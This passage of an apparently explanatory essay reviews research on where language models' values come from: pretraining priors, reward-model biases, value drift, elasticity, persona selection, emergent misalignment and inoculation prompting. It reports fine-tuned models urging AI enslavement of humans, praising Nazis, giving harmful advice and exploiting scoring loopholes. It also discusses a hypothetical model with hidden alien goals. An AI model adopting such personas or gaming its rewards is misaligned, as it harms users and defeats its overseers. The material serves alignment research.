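Schmidt, Amrisha Vaish and Rakoczy, who have run many of the experiments, gave the reply that bears most directly on them. They defend a third option, that children inherit a uniquely human ability to share goals and attention with others, which is not specific to norms. They also pointed out that many of their experiments control for how familiar and regular the actions are, the things a child's surprise should depend on. Heyes answered that such controls rarely test one theory against another. An experiment usually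 checks whether children behave as the theory of shared intentions predicts, but a rival theory may predict the same behaviour.

She is right about the method, but the same complaint applies to her own account, which has not yet been put through the contrasting tests she asks for. She also admits that it lacks a detailed explanation of how language produces explicit thought about norms. The finding that responsiveness to norms develops on a similar timetable in eight societies counts slightly against her account, since we might expect a skill that depends on teaching to develop earlier in some places than in others, as reading does. However, children everywhere grow up with language and with adults who correct them, so culture could also produce a common timetable.

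### Which biases have the best support

The best-supported bias is the tendency to take what other people do as how things should be done. Researchers have found it with several methods, in children and adults and in more than one country, and people show it after seeing very little evidence. A readiness to enforce rules on others is the next best supported. Three-year-olds clearly do this, and their behavior in the property experiment is hard to explain as mere surprise, but the traffic-light study suggests that they do it less often than the daxing experiment implies. For both biases, the evidence that children have them is much stronger than the evidence that they were born with them.

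An intrinsic motive to follow norms is a weaker candidate for a bias in children, because the clearest experiments used adults and children take years to match the adults around them in following norms that require personal sacrifice. The bias towards act-based rules is well established in adults, but it is more likely than not learned.

An innate mechanism devoted to norms is plausible, and the cross-cultural evidence slightly favours it. But general learning, shared intentions and cultural teaching can explain most of the same findings, and hardly any experiments have tested these explanations against each other. The case for innate moral rules is the weakest. Dwyer's argument is the most direct attempt to show that any moral capacity is innate, but even if it succeeded, it would show only that children are born able to tell moral rules from conventional ones, not that they are born knowing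 any moral rules.

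## How far a base model's values survive preference training

If pretraining makes some values easier to instil than others, two different base models given identical later training should end up with different values, or one should need more training to reach the same values. Researchers who compared models in this way found lasting differences. Others followed single models through post-training and found that their values changed a great deal, which seems to suggest the opposite.

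### Reward models that favour love or freedom

Brian Christian and colleagues noticed that two reward models, trained by the same developer on the same preference data, gave their highest scores to different answers to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The model built on Google's Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest, while the one built on Meta's Llama scored variants of "Freedom" highest. Their paper, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, investigates whether this was a general pattern.

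The researchers tested ten leading reward models from a public ranking, four built on Gemma and six on Llama. Because a reward model only scores answers, researchers can submit every token in its vocabulary as an answer and rank the tokens by score. For the main comparison, they used 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst, and scored words from two lists compiled by psychologists. Agency words, such as "success" and "skills", concern a person's own goals, while communion words, such as "friends" and "love", concern relationships.

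Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing, as it should if the scores reflect what the models treat as good. The averages differed by 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations (Cohen's d), a moderate difference with a lot of overlap. Even Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens, with averages of 3.67 and 2.33. Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words.

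A second set of lists covered moral concerns. Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, while Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference for care clearly reversed when the question asked for the worst thing. The differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity stayed the same, so they may partly reflect which words a model scores highly regardless of the question.

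Christian and colleagues then looked for the difference between agency and communion in the underlying language models. They compared the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assigned to 82 nouns from the lists, and found the same pattern in the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions. They also rearranged the formula for ideal reward training to calculate the reward that would turn the instruction-tuned Gemma into the instruction-tuned Llama. After they gave more weight to tokens the models were likely to use, this reward was highest for "Freedom", and only a formatting mark scored lower than "Love". "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of instruction-tuned Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models, and the gap tended to grow with model size.

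#### How much data closes the gap

Since public reward models differ in many ways besides their base, Christian and colleagues also trained their own from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two models was widest at the start, narrowed over the first four checkpoints, and stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. As the models moved towards each other, the Gemma-based one came to score "choice" higher and "neighbors" lower, while the Llama-based one came to score "marriages" and "families" higher.

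They repeated the training with between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from another dataset. More data shrank the gap between Llama and Gemma, which took roughly 100,000 pairs to close. That was not enough for reward models built on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, which favoured communion even more than Gemma's did and still differed from Llama's after the largest run. Two public reward models, one built on Gemma and one on Llama, still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs, although their training method is designed to preserve some of the base model's workings.

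This is fairly direct evidence that the starting point affects how much data it takes to teach a model a value. A developer who wants a reward model to rank communion highly should need less data with Gemma than with Llama. However, the training runs started from instruction-tuned models, so Google's and Meta's post-training may have contributed to the gap, even though the pretrained versions already differed in the same direction. The finding also concerns single words, and love and freedom are both good things, so preferring one to the other doesn't make a model kinder or crueller.

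### Honesty and tact

*Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) studied a choice closer to everyday conduct. Somebody has baked a cake that deserves one star out of five and asks how it tasted. The model picks one of eight replies, which are four descriptions and their negations. People who want to be both informative and kind often say something like "not amazing", which avoids insulting the baker but still conveys that the cake wasn't good.

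Psychologists had already built a mathematical model of how people make this choice. It gives each possible reply a total utility

U = ω_inf · U_inf + ω_soc · U_soc + ω_pre · U_pre

and makes replies with a higher total more likely. U_inf is higher the better the listener can work out the true rating from the reply. U_soc is higher the better the rating the listener will infer. U_pre is higher the better the reply conveys the balance of honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to be seen to have. The three ω's are weights, and Murthy and colleagues estimated them from the language models' choices.

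The experiments used instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each model was trained separately on two preference datasets: UltraFeedback, which is synthetic and stresses truthfulness and following instructions, and HH-RLHF, which contains human judgments that stress helpfulness and harmlessness. Training on each dataset was done once with direct preference optimization (DPO) and once with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that uses a reward model, for a total of eight combinations of model, dataset and algorithm.

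The weights changed most in the first quarter of training. UltraFeedback increased the weight on information, and HH-RLHF increased the weight on kindness. But with either dataset and either method (PPO or DPO), Qwen put more weight on information and less on presentation than Llama did, and further training did not close these gaps. The partial exception was the balance that the models aimed to project, which settled at a similar value in all four PPO combinations of model and dataset, but not with DPO.

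Here too, "base model" means a model that its developer had already post-trained. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, 2025) avoided this problem by fine-tuning two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on both models' instruction data. They measured 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate". Models that shared a pretrained base had more similar biases than models that shared instruction data. The same was true of versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned.

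The grouping was loose, though. On a scale where 1 means perfectly separate clusters and 0 means overlapping ones, grouping by base model scored 0.10 and grouping by instruction data scored 0.03. The result also concerns errors of reasoning, which developers rarely write fine-tuning examples to correct, so a value that developers do train for might not survive as well.

### Elasticity

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) makes the stronger claim that models have "elasticity", a tendency to go back to how they behaved after pretraining when further fine-tuning disturbs them.

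Their argument treats a language model as a way of compressing text. A token that the model gives a probability of p takes −log₂ p bits to store, so a token with a probability of one half costs one bit, and a token with a probability of one in a thousand costs about ten. Training a model to predict a dataset is therefore the same as training it to compress that dataset. But a model of limited size can't compress everything perfectly. Suppose it has to fit a large pretraining dataset D₁, a small alignment dataset D₂ and an even smaller new dataset D₃. As D₃ grows, compression of the other two gets worse, at rates related by

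dγ₂/dl = Θ(k · dγ₁/dl)

Here γ₁ and γ₂ measure how badly the model compresses D₁ and D₂, and l and k are the sizes of D₃ and D₁ relative to D₂. Θ means "equal up to a constant factor". For Olmo 3 7B, k is about 130. A small disturbance would therefore damage what the model learned in post-training on the order of a hundred times as fast as what it learned in pretraining.

Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end. When someone pulls on them, the same force acts on both, but the stiffer one stretches less. Stiffness stands for the amount of data.

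The theorem assumes a particular statistical distribution of the data, which Ji and colleagues name as its main theoretical limitation. It also describes a model fitted to all three datasets together, but developers train on one dataset after another, which can give the latest data disproportionate influence for its size. The theorem is therefore better read as a reason to expect elasticity than as proof that real models have it.

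#### What the experiments measured

Ji and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained model and saved three snapshots along the way. They then trained earlier snapshots to imitate the answers of later ones, and vice versa. Training later snapshots on earlier ones' answers produced a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, across three models and three datasets. Some differences were substantial, such as 0.159 against 0.202, but others were negligible, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The lower loss might mean only that the earlier snapshots' answers were more predictable.

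In the other experiments, models were fine-tuned on 1,000 to 10,000 good examples (either safe replies or positive film reviews) and then on 100 to 2,000 bad ones. Models that had seen more good examples started out better, but they got worse faster after a few bad examples and ended up below the others. The decline then slowed. In larger models and models with more pretraining, the decline was faster at first and slower afterwards.

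These results fit the idea that models tend to spring back towards their pretrained state, and they show that good behaviour from fine-tuning can be easy to undo. But the bad examples themselves pushed the models towards bad behaviour, so a model that got worse was not necessarily returning to its pretrained state. Researchers could test for such a return by training models on data unrelated to the trait and measuring whether they drift back towards the base model.

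Elasticity also does not depend on what the values are. It would help a base model that leaned towards kindness recover from fine-tuning that made it cruel, but it would also erode training to refuse harmful requests if the base model leaned towards complying with any request.

### What post-training changes

If post-training affected only style, values would have to come from pretraining. The superficial alignment hypothesis came close to this view. *LIMA* (2023), which introduced the hypothesis, aimed to show that a small set of examples would be enough to align a model, using just 1,000 prompts and responses.

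Later work supported the claim about style but qualified the rest. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) found that improvements in style and formatting levelled off after 100 examples, but models could also learn new facts in post-training and use them. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that pretraining makes strong performance possible, but getting it from a pretrained model can require a program megabytes or even gigabytes long. After post-training, a program several orders of magnitude shorter is enough. None of this work measured values.

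In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) measured values as the stances that models take on contested questions. They fine-tuned four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families on either WildChat, a dataset of real conversations with an OpenAI chatbot, or Alpaca, a dataset of synthetic instructions and answers. At intervals during training, they asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics and used GPT-4o to classify each answer as supportive of the topic, opposed to it or neutral.

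Supervised fine-tuning changed the models' stances quickly. On immigration, training on WildChat raised the smallest Llama's probability of a neutral answer by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. Training on Alpaca raised it by only one point, but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 15. These shifts match the datasets, since 72.3 per cent of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67 per cent of the Alpaca ones were supportive. The developers had mostly wanted to teach models to follow instructions, not to take a position on immigration.

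Preference training on UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF then changed the stances very little. Bhatia and colleagues suspected this was because the preferred and rejected responses in these datasets usually take much the same position and differ mainly in tone or length. So they built 9,453 pairs in which one response supported a position and the other opposed it. DPO on these pairs changed the model considerably. When the pairs rewarded support for immigration, which the fine-tuned model already favoured, its probability of support rose by 53 points. When they rewarded opposition, the model moved only partway towards opposing it. PPO still barely changed the model, probably because it penalises moving away from the starting model.

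Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers reported a similar result for much larger models in 2026. They gave pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only supervised fine-tuning, and the resulting models scored much like the finished products on tests of refusals, unsafe replies, ethical dilemmas and cheating. Reinforcement learning is therefore an unlikely source of these properties in Gemini, but the comparison doesn't show whether they come from pretraining or fine-tuning, because every model tested had both.

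#### The Olmo 3 studies

Olmo 3's developers released the model from every training stage, so researchers can see when its values change. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* ranked 265 values in the 7-billion-parameter version at each stage, using 43,960 questions that each force a choice between two values. The ranking changed most during supervised fine-tuning on instructions and during direct preference optimization (DPO). It changed very little during reinforcement learning, perhaps because the rewards came only from tasks with checkable answers.

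Safety values rose in the ranking after fine-tuning, which included examples written to promote safety, but fell again after DPO, and the finished model gave safety little priority. These shifts may partly reflect changes in how often the model refused, since refusals were the answers that best expressed many of the safety values. A model that refuses less will therefore seem to have changed dozens of values at once. The researchers built a second test without refusals, and many of the values still moved together, though less closely.

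*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that the same model was also more than twice as likely to agree sycophantically with users after DPO, and that reinforcement learning did not undo the change.

### How both findings can hold

Studies of value drift compare a model with an earlier version of itself, while studies of inherited bias compare two models that have had the same training. Both kinds of study can find large effects. Suppose one base model answers kindly with a probability of 0.20 and another with a probability of 0.05, and ideal reward training multiplies each model's odds of a kind answer by 20. The first model ends at 0.83 and the second at 0.51. Training has changed both models a lot, but the gap between them has grown from 15 to 32 percentage points.

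The training method also matters. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used survey questions that the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, answered differently. They made eleven versions of Llama 3.1 8B by varying the mix of answers in the fine-tuning data, and the versions' agreement with Democrats rather than Republicans ranged from 0 to 99 per cent. They then tried to bring each version back to an even balance.

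A second round of supervised fine-tuning restored the balance in all eleven models, using mixtures that were 40 to 60 per cent Democratic. DPO on balanced data left the models close to where they had started, and the most partisan ones needed data with a clear majority of opposing answers. After some training sequences that included reinforcement learning, no mixture could restore the balance. So preference training preserves much of a model's existing values, which supervised fine-tuning can replace. This fits both the rapid changes that Bhatia and colleagues saw in supervised fine-tuning and the lasting gaps between reward models, which learn from preference pairs.

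But the training method can't be the whole explanation. Itzhak and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning, and Murthy and colleagues studied models that had a round of it before preference training, yet in both cases the models still differed by base. The rest probably depends on what the training examples cover. Liu and colleagues found that their training had less effect on questions it did not cover. Few fine-tuning datasets contain much about whether love is greater than freedom, or how to describe a friend's bad cake, so the base model's leaning on such matters can survive because nothing in the later training counteracts it.

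This only partly supports the second premise. Pretrained models differ in their leanings, and those leanings make some results of preference training harder to reach than others. But supervised examples that directly address a value can often override the leaning in either direction. Liu and colleagues trained the same pretrained Llama to side almost entirely with Democrats or with Republicans. They did not measure whether one side took fewer examples, so they could have missed a small difference in the number needed.

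Two of the experiments come close to the test the premise needs, in which copies of one model learn opposed values from matched data. Bhatia and colleagues used DPO to reward either support or opposition. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* trained Olmo 3 on 16,000 preference pairs, then repeated the training with the better and worse labels swapped. The swapped labels favoured refusals, as the model's earlier fine-tuning had, and changed its values more than the original labels did. In both experiments, strengthening an existing leaning was easier than reversing it. Supervised fine-tuning had helped to create these leanings, so the experiments show that a prior can make one value easier to learn than its opposite, but they don't show that pretraining supplies such a prior.

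Comparing Llama with Gemma or Qwen also cannot show where an inherited leaning comes from, because these models differ in design as well as in pretraining text. To find out whether the text is responsible, researchers have to change it while keeping the design the same.

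## Characters learned from text and how fine-tuning selects among them

The leading proposal for how pretraining text might shape the values a model picks up later is that the model learns a stock of characters, which researchers call personas. Knowing what sort of person is speaking helps a model predict the next line of a novel or a forum argument, so pretraining teaches it to simulate a great many people. Fine-tuning then selects which persona answers the user.

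### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) named this idea and stated it most fully in *The Persona Selection Model*. They don't claim the idea is original, since other researchers had been describing language models as simulators of characters since 2022. In one of their examples, a short story that a base model helped to write, Linda asks an ex-colleague, David, to recommend her for a job he secretly wants, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. To continue such a story well, a model needs some representation of what David wants and what Linda doesn't know.

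On this account, post-training refines one character, the Assistant, whose lines the model predicts when it replies to a user. Each training example pairs a prompt x with a response y, and Marks and colleagues suggest asking, "What sort of character would say y in response to x?" Training on the example should make the Assistant more like that character, even in traits the example doesn't show.

The second premise depends on this kind of head start. Suppose that in human writing, people who admit their mistakes also tend to be patient and careful. A model that has learned this doesn't need separate training on each trait, because a few examples of admitting mistakes will make the whole character more likely. A combination of traits that rarely occurs in text should take much more training.

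Marks and colleagues also argue that training would reuse these characters instead of building something new, because a network that can already simulate people pursuing goals needs only a modest adjustment to produce a helpful character. They compare this reuse with evolution, which adapted the same forelimb bones for different purposes in different vertebrates.

### Emergent misalignment

The best-known evidence comes from an experiment whose effects were much broader than its designers expected. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks. In each task, a user asked for ordinary help and the assistant responded with code that contained a security hole, without mentioning it. For example, when a user asked for a function that copies a file, the assistant supplied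 one that also let every user of the computer alter the copy.

The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code on more than 80 per cent of new tasks, as expected. But it also said that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology and gave harmful advice to people who had asked harmless questions. On eight selected questions, 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. With the newer GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50 per cent. These eight questions bring out the effect unusually well, though. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports a rate of 6 per cent for the fine-tuned GPT-4o on a wider set of 48 questions.

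Betley and colleagues ran several controls. Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user had explicitly asked for it, for instance to teach a security class. Since the insecure code was the same with and without the request, learning to write it can't by itself be what turned the model against people. Betley and colleagues proposed that the effect depends on the intent the assistant's behaviour seems to reveal.

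#### One example as an update over three characters

The persona selection model predicts both results, and Bayes' rule explains why. Marks and colleagues describe a strict version of their view in which fine-tuning works roughly like conditioning. Each example is evidence about who is speaking, so it gives more weight to the characters who would have produced it.

Suppose there are only three candidates for the Assistant. The numbers are invented for illustration.

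| | Helper | Careless coder | Saboteur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight before fine-tuning | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Chance of writing insecure code unasked | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Weight after one such example | 0.59 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Weight after three such examples | 0.005 | 0.20 | 0.79 |

For the saboteur, multiplying 0.01 by 0.50 gives 0.005. The corresponding products are 0.019 for the helper and 0.008 for the careless coder. The three add up to 0.032, so the saboteur's weight after one example is 0.005 divided by 0.032, or about 0.16.

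Now suppose that the saboteur gives malicious advice to half of the people who say they are bored, and the other two characters never do. Before fine-tuning, the model would give bored users such advice 0.5 per cent of the time. After fine-tuning on three examples of insecure code, it would do so about 40 per cent of the time, although no example mentioned boredom or advice.

In the control, the user asks for insecure code, so all three characters would probably write it, say with a probability of 0.90 each. Each example then multiplies every weight by the same number, and rescaling the weights to add up to one cancels this out, so the saboteur's weight stays at 0.01 however many examples there are.

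The calculation gets the direction of the change right but not its size. After 6,000 examples, Bayes' rule would give the saboteur practically all the weight, yet GPT-4o still answered most questions acceptably. Perhaps a saboteur behaves well most of the time, or perhaps fine-tuning shifts weight between characters far less than Bayes' rule would. The account doesn't specify which, so it doesn't predict how much bad behaviour will spread.

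The control does not always give such a clear result. Nadaf repeated the comparison on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and found misaligned answers in 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of cases after training on insecure code, and in 4.5 to 8.0 per cent after training on the educational version. In the first training step, unrequested insecure code pushed the model slightly harder towards misaligned answers than the educational version did, but this difference did not appear in the answers it later wrote.

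#### Whether fine-tuning only erodes safety training

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) offers a rival explanation that does not involve characters. It argues that narrow fine-tuning erodes a model's earlier safety training, so the bad behaviour that training had suppressed returns.

Two results in Betley and colleagues' article suggest that the erosion of safety training does not fully explain why narrow fine-tuning can make a model broadly malicious. They fine-tuned some models to comply with harmful requests, which undoes safety training directly, and those models did not become broadly malicious. They also fine-tuned a base model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which had no post-training to erode. It answered every question with code, so they posed their questions as part of a web-programming task. The version trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers at a high rate, unlike the version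 trained on secure code. This result is also some of the best evidence that models learn the link between bad code and bad conduct during pretraining. But the web-programming task makes misaligned answers hard to count, because a line of code that displays "join my cult" is both a security flaw and a sinister remark.

Erosion may still contribute. Zhang and colleagues built two fine-tuning sets from a chemistry question-and-answer forum, one from the most upvoted answers and one from the most downvoted. Both sets made a model broadly misaligned, though the downvoted answers did so more. It is hard to see why popular chemistry answers would be evidence of a villainous character.

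### Inoculation prompting

If a training example's effect depends on what it implies about the Assistant, developers should be able to make a bad example harmless by changing its context. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between praising a child for bullying, which teaches bullying, and praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches acting.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested this with system prompts, the instructions that come before a conversation. They added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to every example of insecure code and fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on those examples. When they then removed the line, the model still wrote insecure code, but its misalignment elsewhere almost disappeared. The same line worked for two other datasets, one of which taught models to exploit loopholes in how their work was scored.

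The meaning of the line mattered. A prompt saying that the code often contains a subtle error also worked, but a closely matched prompt that didn't mention errors did not. The researchers suggest that an instruction that leads the model to expect the bad behaviour makes the example less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change in general. In another paper, called *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers and colleagues (2025) found support for this in a small test with traits such as brevity and playfulness. The more strongly a prompt brought out a trait before training, the better it generally protected the model from acquiring that trait.

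The third dataset used by Tan and colleagues is harder for the persona account to explain. It contained nothing harmful, only unusual tastes in art, music and books, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, yet training on it also made models misaligned. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model treats odd tastes as a sign of ill will. That may be right, but an account that can explain this result after the fact could probably have explained the opposite result too. For the account to predict the result, researchers would have to measure beforehand how strongly a model associates odd tastes with ill will.

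#### What inoculation leaves behind

Inoculation is less effective than it first appears. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that, in one setting, inoculated models gave misaligned answers 6 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent without inoculation. Some innocent-looking system prompts raised the rate considerably, including one that told the model to adopt a helpful, honest and harmless character. Tan and colleagues found that the prompt "You write secure code" could also bring the misalignment back.

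*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports a similar effect with an invented word that marked the setting in which bad behaviour was expected. Prompts containing the word raised misalignment, often even when they said the setting did not apply. Someone inferring a speaker's character would take "you are not in quarantine" to cancel the cue. These models seem to respond partly to the word's presence alone, which is a simpler association than inferring what kind of speaker would say something.

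Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, propose a refinement that would explain both the protection and its limits. On this account, a model has a default persona, which influences its behaviour in every context, and local personas that particular prompts call up. Training under a prompt close to the default changes the default persona, so the learned behaviour also appears under other prompts. Training under a distant prompt mostly changes the local persona. They fine-tuned 120 models on four behaviours, one of which was mentioning goblins, using 15 different system prompts. The further a prompt's internal representation was from the default before training, the more the behaviour stayed confined to that prompt. The correlation averaged 0.72 for one starting model and 0.59 for the other. An instruction to be evil is presumably far from the default, so what a model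 learns under it would mostly appear only under that prompt and similar ones.

### Looking for the characters inside the model

If fine-tuning selects among existing characters, the network should contain traces of them before fine-tuning. Marks and colleagues describe how researchers at OpenAI found a pattern of activity in GPT-4o that controls emergent misalignment. Strengthening the pattern produced misaligned answers, and weakening it suppressed them. The same pattern appears when the model processes quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents.

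Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, extended this to four openly available models. In Gemma 3 27B, strengthening a single feature linked to "evil" chatbot personas made 62 per cent of answers misaligned, compared with 35 per cent after harmful fine-tuning. Strengthening randomly chosen features had almost no effect. The researchers then searched a million web documents for those that most activated the harmful features, and found recurring stories of villains and domination.

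But when they fine-tuned models on those documents, the models did not reliably become misaligned. Fine-tuning on questions and answers that another model had written from the same material did cause misalignment. Vetter and colleagues conclude that either the format or the machine-written phrasing matters. An effect of format would fit the persona account well because, unlike a story about a tyrant, a tyrannical reply in the Assistant's own voice is evidence that the Assistant is a tyrant.

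Nadaf intervened most directly. He gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct identical responses, told it that the speaker was either reckless or careful, and compared its internal activity to find a small set of directions that represent the difference. Blocking these directions throughout a harmful fine-tuning run cut misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, while blocking random directions made no difference. Adding them to a model without harmful fine-tuning made up to 45.4 per cent of its answers misaligned. However, the blocking also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour it was being trained on, so it may have worked by preventing learning rather than by keeping it narrow. And because the model had already been post-trained, the experiment can't show that the directions came from pretraining.

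### How much the starting point explains

What a model learned before narrow fine-tuning only partly explains how it behaves afterwards, although the persona account treats that earlier learning as the main cause. Zhang and colleagues used a model's internal activity before fine-tuning to predict how well it would later behave on different questions, and their predictions captured only 20 to 50 per cent of the variation. The correlation between the pretrained model's scores and the misaligned model's was weaker, averaging about 0.3 at best. As they point out, fine-tuning one model on finance and on medicine does not spoil the same answers to the same degree, as it would if the starting point explained everything.

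That moderately supports the account, under which training examples matter because different examples should favour different characters. But the network's activity also reflects many things besides characters, such as a question's subject or how much room the question leaves for a harmful reply, so even the variation that this activity predicts may have other causes.

*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* is the only one of these studies to vary the pretraining data. In its artificial world, more pretraining exposure to the misaligned variant widened the later spread for a hard task but barely did so for an easy one. If more exposure gives a character more weight, we would expect an effect on both tasks.

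That world contained no characters, however. The "misaligned" variant was a different rule for choosing which parts of a sequence to repeat, and neither rule was better than the other. The study therefore can't refute the persona account, but it removes one argument for it. Behaviour learned in one domain spread to others in a small network that had not been trained on text about people, so wide spread alone doesn't prove that fine-tuning has selected a character.

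The same researchers found that models trained to give bad medical advice in ordinary language also gave bad advice about finance or sport. Changing the task from advice to summarising or critique reduced the misbehaviour more than changing the topic did. Simple malice doesn't explain this difference, since a malicious person would presumably be malicious across tasks as well as topics. Part of the reason may be that a summary offers fewer opportunities to do harm.

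In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) found more regularity. They fine-tuned five models from several families in many different ways to give unsafe advice, and compared how often each model gave it in the domain it was trained on and in others. After a standard transformation of the rates, the results for each pair of domains fell close to a single line that the different models shared. We would expect this if models trained on much the same text had learned much the same associations. But unsafe advice spread less when they adjusted only the last three layers of the network than when they adjusted only the first three. If examples were simply evidence about a speaker, it shouldn't matter much which layers were adjusted.

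#### Whether the villain is one character

Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, asked misaligned models whether a description of an aligned AI or one of a misaligned AI fitted them better. Models fine-tuned on bad financial, medical or sports advice chose the misaligned description in 96 to 100 per cent of runs. Models fine-tuned on insecure code, bad legal advice or bad security advice always chose the aligned one, even though the legal and security models were among the most harmful. The researchers note that the persona selection model doesn't predict how coherent a new character will be.

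The second group may still be coherent, since a deceitful character would also claim to be good. Weckauff and colleagues instead favour the view that fine-tuning can change harmful behaviour and self-description separately, and their preliminary look at the models' internal activity supports this. If they are right, fine-tuning selects among bundles of separable traits more than among whole characters.

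Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, suspect that harmful fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to simulate characters. They had models from four families fill in a moral questionnaire while playing 100 different people. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o gave the most extreme ratings 73 per cent of the time, up from 19 per cent, and the models' answers in a given role became less stable. Training on secure code had much of the same effect, raising extreme ratings to 48 per cent, so some of the damage comes from narrow fine-tuning of any kind.

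### The authors' own doubts

Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is, and they describe a range of views on what lies behind the Assistant. At one end, the model is like an operating system running a simulation, and all the goals belong to the simulated character. At the other, the model has alien goals of its own and plays the Assistant only as long as that serves those goals. In between, post-training might add a simple mechanism that switches between characters, for instance to whichever one keeps the user talking. The system would then maximise engagement even though no single character wanted to.

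Some of their evidence counts against the purest version, in which a post-trained model merely predicts text about a particular character. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user flips a coin to choose between a task the model tends to prefer and a seriously harmful one, and had the model continue it. In one case it wrote "heads", which led to the preferred task, 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent of the time, while the base model was usually close to even. The Assistant's preferences had therefore affected what the model wrote as the user. Marks and colleagues think these preferences may simply leak into everything the model writes, but they don't rule out that the model itself has acquired them. Other studies have found that a small share of internal features exist only after post-training, and many of these involve refusing requests.

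Marks and colleagues' largest doubt about their account concerns reinforcement learning. Networks that start from random weights have learned to play Go better than any person without seeing a human game, so goal-directed behaviour can arise without characters learned from text. As developers rely more on such training, a model's behaviour may depend less on those characters. Marks and colleagues had not noticed their account becoming less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they think it could.

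### A helper and a villain

The account supports the second premise, though in an unexpected way. It holds that pretraining makes familiar combinations of traits easy to learn. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work which found that models become generally misaligned more easily than they become misaligned on a single subject. An assistant that is treacherous only about code is apparently harder to produce than one that is treacherous about everything, as one would expect if few people in the training text are treacherous about just one subject.

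The third premise gets much less support, because fine-tuning on a narrow set of good examples can bring out a broadly decent character, just as a narrow set of bad examples brings out a villainous one. In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) started with a model trained to be helpful but not safe, and fine-tuned it on good responses to just two kinds of harmful request, one of them harassment. The model became safer across the board, including on kinds of harm missing from the examples. Models trained on responses that reasoned from consequences also came to agree more with consequentialist beliefs in general.

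Some evidence suggests that the decent character is the easier of the two to reach. When OpenAI's researchers trained models on a mix of good and insecure code, broad misalignment appeared only when at least 75 per cent of the examples were insecure. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* found that training misaligned models on good examples from almost any topic and task reduced their misalignment to nearly zero. But post-training had already made these models strongly favour the helper character before the experiments began. The one comparison with a base model suggests the opposite. After training on the same insecure code, Betley and colleagues' base model gave misaligned answers more often than its post-trained counterpart, though they caution that the difference may not hold for other models.

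A prior over characters favours decency only if it gives decent characters more weight. The weights depend on which characters appear in the pretraining text and which of them the model associates with an AI assistant, and some machines in fiction behave badly.

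## Whether training text can supply a prosocial prior

The third premise, that the more easily learned values are on balance prosocial, therefore depends on what the training text contains. Some researchers test whether base models trained on ordinary text favour cooperation and decency. Others change the text, usually by adding documents about well-behaved AI, and check whether the model's behaviour changes.

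### What base models know

A base model's behavior varies with the prompt. *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans* (2026) explains that such a model learns from billions of snippets of text, each written in a context that the snippet doesn't state. The model has to infer the context from the prompt, so it may continue a letter of condolence kindly and a blackmail note cruelly. A prosocial tendency would have to appear across many prompts that don't establish the speaker's character.

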